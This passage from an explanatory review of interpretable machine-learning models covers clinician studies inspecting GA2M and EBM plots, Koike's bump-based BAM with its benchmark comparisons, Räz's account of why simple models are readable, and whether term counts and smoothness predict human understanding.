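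The doctors were right 83% of the time. Since guessing gives 50%, this is what we would expect if they knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. They typically said they felt certain of their understanding. They did about as well on heat maps as on curves.

The doctors then decided which of the eight functions to keep in the model. They agreed barely more than they would have by chance, scoring 0.01 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues explain that some doctors kept most functions and would treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. So the edits that make a GA2M safe may depend heavily on who makes them.

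A later study, *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), describes how two senior physicians and the model's developer together examined every function in an EBM. The model used 80 curves and five heat maps to predict which patients would return to intensive care within three days. The reviewers noticed that the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting time, so five curves learned from earlier patients no longer applied. In all, they removed 18 functions. The remaining model was about as accurate as gradient boosting with all 1,423 available features.

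The 18 functions included all five heat maps, which had the highest importance scores in the model. One of them combined age with how much a patient's base excess, a measure of acidity in the blood, had varied over three days. Patients over 71.5 years old had a high risk if their base excess had varied a lot, those between 59.5 and 71.5 had a slightly raised risk if it had varied little, and younger patients had a lower risk however much it had varied. The team could follow this pattern but couldn't tell what it meant clinically, because doctors don't usually consider these two features together.

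The two studies seem to disagree about heat maps, perhaps because the doctors in 2020 mainly had to say what a plot showed, while the team in 2022 had to decide whether it made sense. Leaving out the rejected heat maps did not hurt the model's performance here, because adding them had lowered the AUC from 0.681 to 0.646.

The team also noticed that its members tended to make up explanations for a function without clear evidence. They relied more on the algorithm when a function was harder to interpret, although an inspection is supposed to make people rely on it less in such cases.

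### What 180 plots ask of a reader

The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per function. InterpretML includes five pairs per feature by default, so an EBM with 30 features has 30 curves and 150 heat maps. At the same pace, a team would need nine hours to inspect it, or about 23 hours if it included all 435 possible pairs. The pneumonia model, with 46 single-feature terms and ten pairs, would take less than three hours.

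A more basic difficulty is that readers have to combine the plots. Each heat map involves two features, so with 150 heat maps the average feature appears in ten of them. To see how age affects the prediction for one patient, a reader adds the age curve to one slice from each of ten heat maps. Software can do this instantly and exactly, but the slices depend on the patient's other features. If each of the ten features paired with age had only a high and a low value, there could be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different age curves. The model would still be decomposable, but nobody could keep them all in mind.

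Making a model short enough to inspect can reduce its accuracy. In the 2020 study, a GA2M with all 714 features had an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.850 for the version with 34 curves and 34 heat maps. The shorter version was still much better than a logistic regression with the same 34 features, which had an AUC of 0.794.

### BAM and its single bumps

In his paper on the bivariate additive model (BAM), Koike argues that the shape of each plot is also a problem, because the surfaces that EBMs and NODE-GAM learn are too irregular for an expert to check against existing knowledge. When he trained an EBM on data about 712 Titanic passengers, its functions for age and fare were too jagged to show a clear trend.

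BAM replaces the surface for each pair with a single bump or dip, which contributes

a × exp(−½(u² + v²))

Here a is the height at the centre, which is negative for a dip. The numbers u and v are distances from the centre along two perpendicular axes, each divided by a width. The bump can lie at any angle, and it can be asymmetric because each axis can have a different width on either side of the centre. Eight numbers describe the bump completely: one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths. By comparison, a heat map in an EBM can have 4,096 cells.

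Suppose a bump is centred at age 75 and a blood pressure of 160, where it adds 2 to the log-odds. Its width is 10 years below age 75 and 30 years above it. At the same blood pressure, the bump adds 2 × e^−0.5 ≈ 1.2 for a 65-year-old and 1.9 for an 85-year-old.

BAM also chooses the pairs during training. Each bump starts with two weighted mixtures of all the features, and training gradually concentrates each mixture on one feature. If both mixtures concentrate on the same feature, the bump becomes a curve. The result depends on the random starting values, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error.

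Koike's Titanic example has only three bumps, which combine sex with ticket class, age with class, and sex with the number of siblings or spouses on board. For one passenger, the constant and the three contributions add up to −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of that total comes from the dip for age and class, which is centred on older passengers in third class. He points out that this matches the historical record.

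For his main comparison, Koike used 15 bumps. Lower RMSE and higher AUC are better.

| Dataset | BAM with 15 bumps | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (RMSE) | 66.0 | 99.8 | 49.4 |
| California house prices (RMSE) | 0.589 | 0.550 | 0.462 |
| Wine quality (RMSE) | 0.721 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.869 | 0.857 | 0.865 |
| High income (AUC) | 0.912 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
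| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.831 |

On the bike data, BAM achieves two thirds of the improvement that an EBM gains from adding pairs, but its error is still a third higher than that of the EBM with pairs. BAM uses 15 plots, while an EBM with default settings produces 78 plots for these 13 features.

The other results are less favourable to BAM. On house prices and wine quality, it is less accurate than an EBM without pairs, which also has fewer plots to read. The EBM needs only eight curves for house prices and 11 for wine quality, each showing one feature, although the curves might be more jagged. On the diabetes data, logistic regression does as well as BAM. The differences on the Titanic data are too small to be meaningful, since the scores varied by about 0.04 between splits of the data.

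Bumps may not be the most compact choice, even on the bike data. BAM's 15 bumps account for about 87% of the variation in rentals, while Enouen and Liu reached 84% with one surface and one curve. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tests, but it suggests that one detailed surface can replace many simple ones.

Koike found that accuracy generally improves with more bumps, so users can decide how much they are willing to inspect. But he ran no user study, and his only evidence that BAM is easier to understand is the plots themselves. A BAM also has no separate main effects. In the Titanic model, sex appears in two bumps, so a reader has to combine them to learn how it affects survival. Koike leaves for future work whether the bumps are unique and how much they can replace one another.

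### Why simple models are readable at all

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that even the interpretability of simple models needs an explanation, although it seems obvious that a single bump is easier to understand than a jagged surface. He asks only how people understand the function a trained model computes, not whether that function is true of the world.

His main examples are linear models and small decision trees, which people understand in different ways. In a linear model, changing a feature has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all others. In a tree, readers can't infer the other predictions from the prediction at one leaf, so they have to see how the tree divides up all the cases, which a drawing of the tree shows.

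Linear models and small decision trees are both readable, but no simple mathematical property explains why. A small tree's predictions can jump, and can rise and then fall as a feature increases, so its readability can't come from being linear, smooth or monotonic. The only functions that a linear model and a tree can both represent are constants.

Räz finds a similar contrast between GAMs and MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines). A GAM allows almost any curve but no interactions, while MARS allows interactions but builds its formula by adding up products of simple bent lines such as max(0, x − 3). In both cases, a reader first uses the formula to see which features act alone and which act together, and then studies the parts, often by plotting them. To make sense of a plot, the reader therefore needs to understand how the parts fit together, and many people in the survey by Kaur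 and colleagues did not.

According to Räz, four things make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated effects of single features, and higher-order or more complex interactions. Because these trade off against each other, he doubts that one scale can rank all models. For example, a tree with three tests can contain a three-way interaction and still be easy to read, while a GAM with 100 jagged curves has no interactions but is hard to understand. BAM makes a trade-off similar to that of MARS, allowing many interactions but keeping the shapes simple.

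Räz thinks we can say clearly what people can understand about each kind of model, even without a definition of interpretability that covers them all, so he doesn't conclude that the idea is meaningless. He bases his argument on the models' formulas, so it can't show which trade-off works best for actual readers.

### Whether term counts and smooth curves predict understanding

User studies are expensive, so researchers often rely on properties that a computer can measure, such as how many features or terms a model has and how smooth its curves are.

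In the apartment experiments, people were better at guessing a clear model's predictions when it used fewer features, but they were no better at following the model or correcting its mistakes. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested post-hoc explanations and found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to identify the more accurate model (estimated effect 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

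Longer explanations seem to take more effort to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the length and complexity of explanations in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* and, in Kaur and colleagues' summary, found that longer ones overload people. But counting terms gives equal weight to a single coefficient, a bump with eight numbers and a heat map with thousands of cells. Sparse models can also hide bias, as Chang and colleagues found with GAMs.

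The 2020 study of doctors offers some support for smoothness. Hegselmann and colleagues asked what made the plots hard to interpret, and two complaints came up seven times each. One was that risk fluctuated with small changes in a feature, which supports Koike's objection to irregular surfaces. The other was that heat maps showed only weak signals without sharp borders. This complaint could also apply to BAM, because its bumps fade out gradually.

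Smoothness can also remove useful evidence. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, the spike at age 38 revealed the faulty data. A model made of broad bumps would probably have blurred the spike, making the fault harder for a reader to notice.

A simple shape doesn't guarantee understanding either. The heat map for age and base excess could be reduced to a few rules about three age groups, but the team still rejected it because the combination meant nothing to them. Another reader might know what it means, so understanding can't be judged from the model alone. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions of interpretability, some of which allow for such differences. One states that a model can be adequately interpretable for one person but not for another, and Rudin's makes interpretability depend on the field in which people use the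 model. Even within one hospital department, medical specialists judged 89% of the statements about the eight plots correctly and residents 78%, though with only four doctors in each group this difference could be due to chance.
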